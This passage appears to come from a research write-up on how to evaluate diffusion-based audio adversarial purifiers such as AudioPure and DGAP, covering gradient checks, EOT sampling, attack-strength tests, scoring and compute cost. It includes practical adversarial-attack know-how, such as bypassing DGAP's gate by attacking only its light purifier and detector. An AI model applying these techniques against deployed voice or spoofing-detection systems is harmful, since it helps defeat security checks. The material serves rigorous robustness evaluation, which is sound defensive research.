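Let L be the loss of the whole defended pipeline with its noise fixed, g the computed gradient and u a direction of length 1. If g is correct, then for a small distance h

( L(x + h · u) − L(x − h · u) ) / 2h ≈ g · u

The evaluator should test the direction of g, where the slope should equal the length of g, and several random directions. The random directions are needed because testing only the direction of g would miss any part of the true gradient perpendicular to g. On their own they are a weak check, because in 16,000 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so both sides of the formula are small.

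In the two-dimensional example at the start, identity BPDA gives the gradient (1, 3), which has length 3.16. The measured slope in that direction is only 0.316, because the purifier deletes the second coordinate. A mismatch like this means the gradient is approximate or the code has a bug. The evaluator should fix the mismatch before treating any later result as evidence of robustness.

A second check sets h to the size of one attack step. If the slopes match only at much smaller distances, the gradient is exact but may still be useless for the attack. Du and colleagues' energy-based purifier had this problem until they retrained its network with a smooth activation. DGAP's gate could cause a similar problem because its yes-or-no decision has no useful slope. The attacker can replace that decision with a smooth one when computing gradients.

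### Fixed noise, then fresh noise

If accuracy stays high when the attacker knows the noise, the noise's unpredictability can't be the reason. Either the denoiser shrinks the perturbation, or the attack is failing to find a perturbation that would work. Larger budgets help tell these apart.

If accuracy is low with known noise but high with fresh noise, the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. The evaluator should then keep doubling the number of EOT samples. *ADBM* found that 20 were enough for DiffPure, but audio may need more. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number the evaluator can run, the score is only an upper limit on robustness.

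EOT made almost no difference in the original AudioPure test. If it again makes little difference with a verified gradient, the randomness apparently matters little, and accuracy should be similar with known and fresh noise. A large gap between the two would suggest that averaging doesn't suit this purifier. The evaluator could then try giving more weight to the runs that are easiest to fool, as DiffHammer does.

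### Making the attack stronger

Accuracy often levels off as the number of attack steps grows, even when the attack is poor, so increasing the perturbation budget is a better check. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a spoken "three" with a "five", so accuracy has to reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing. The evaluator should also test random noise at every budget, because loud noise alone could lower accuracy by drowning out the speech.

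If measured accuracy rises with the budget by more than chance would explain, the attack at the larger budget missed some successful perturbations. Starting each attack from the result at the previous budget reduces this problem. On one-second recordings, the L2 attack can also start from the finished L-infinity perturbation.

The evaluator next tries recordings optimised against plain noise, AudioPure at depth 1 and the one-shot version of the purifier, along with a query-based attack such as FAKEBOB. If any of these works better than the direct attack, the direct attack was too weak. The evaluator can then keep the most damaging version of each recording, but should choose it using one set of purifications and score it using another, so that a lucky draw doesn't count as a stronger attack.

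The smooth attack that defeated voting on images is also worth adapting to audio, for which Kassis and colleagues suggest using one-dimensional filters. The attack would need a limit on audibility in place of its image-similarity limit, perhaps from a hearing model like the one Makarov and colleagues used. If the limit were too loose, the test would count plainly audible changes as successful attacks.

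### Scoring the finished recordings

The evaluator should purify each finished recording about 50 times with fresh noise. Average accuracy across the runs applies to a system that purifies once, and the accuracy of their vote applies to one that combines several runs. For a system that allows repeated attempts, the evaluator should use the any-failure score, which counts a recording as a failure if any attempt fails, and calculate it for the number of attempts the operator permits.

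If the average is much higher than the any-failure score, limiting attempts would help. If the vote does worse than the average, many recordings must fail on more than half of their runs. Clean recordings need the same three scores for comparison.

Rescoring a finished attack takes much less time than repeating it. For their energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues report 27 seconds per image for rescoring and 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. But extra purifications don't make up for a small test set. Testing 1,000 recordings instead of 100 would cut the margin of error on AudioPure's 84% from about seven points to two.

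### What the test would cost

AudioPure at depth 3 uses its network three times per run. With 100 attack steps and 20 EOT samples, one recording needs

3 × 100 × 20 = 6,000

forward passes through the network, and as many backward passes. The table gives the equivalent for other purifiers. The figures for spectrogram purifiers are for one window, which in DGAP covers about two seconds of audio.

| Purifier | Network uses per run | Forward passes | Backward passes |
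|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, depth 3 | 3 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| DGAP on AASIST, light purification only | About 40 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| DiffPure, depth 100 | 100 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| WavePurifier | 136 | 272,000 | 272,000 |
| DGAP on AASIST, light and strong purification | About 320 | 640,000 | 640,000 |

DiffPure therefore needs 33 times as many passes as AudioPure. Checkpointing, which AudioPure doesn't need, would roughly double the number of forward passes.

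Bai and colleagues found that depth-3 AudioPure takes about 0.2 seconds to purify one second of speech on a consumer graphics card. The attack runs the purifier 2,000 times, so the forward passes take about seven minutes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the total is around 20 minutes per recording, or 34 hours for 100 recordings. At the slower speed that Wu and colleagues measured, 100 recordings would take about six days. Trying many budgets and EOT sizes would multiply the time, but the evaluator could test them on 20 recordings and use the full set only for the final settings.

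DGAP takes far longer to run. On AASIST, 2,000 runs of the light purifier would take over three hours per recording, and running both purifiers each time would take 27 hours, not counting backward passes. An evaluator could start by attacking only the light purifier and the detector, which is enough to get past the gate.
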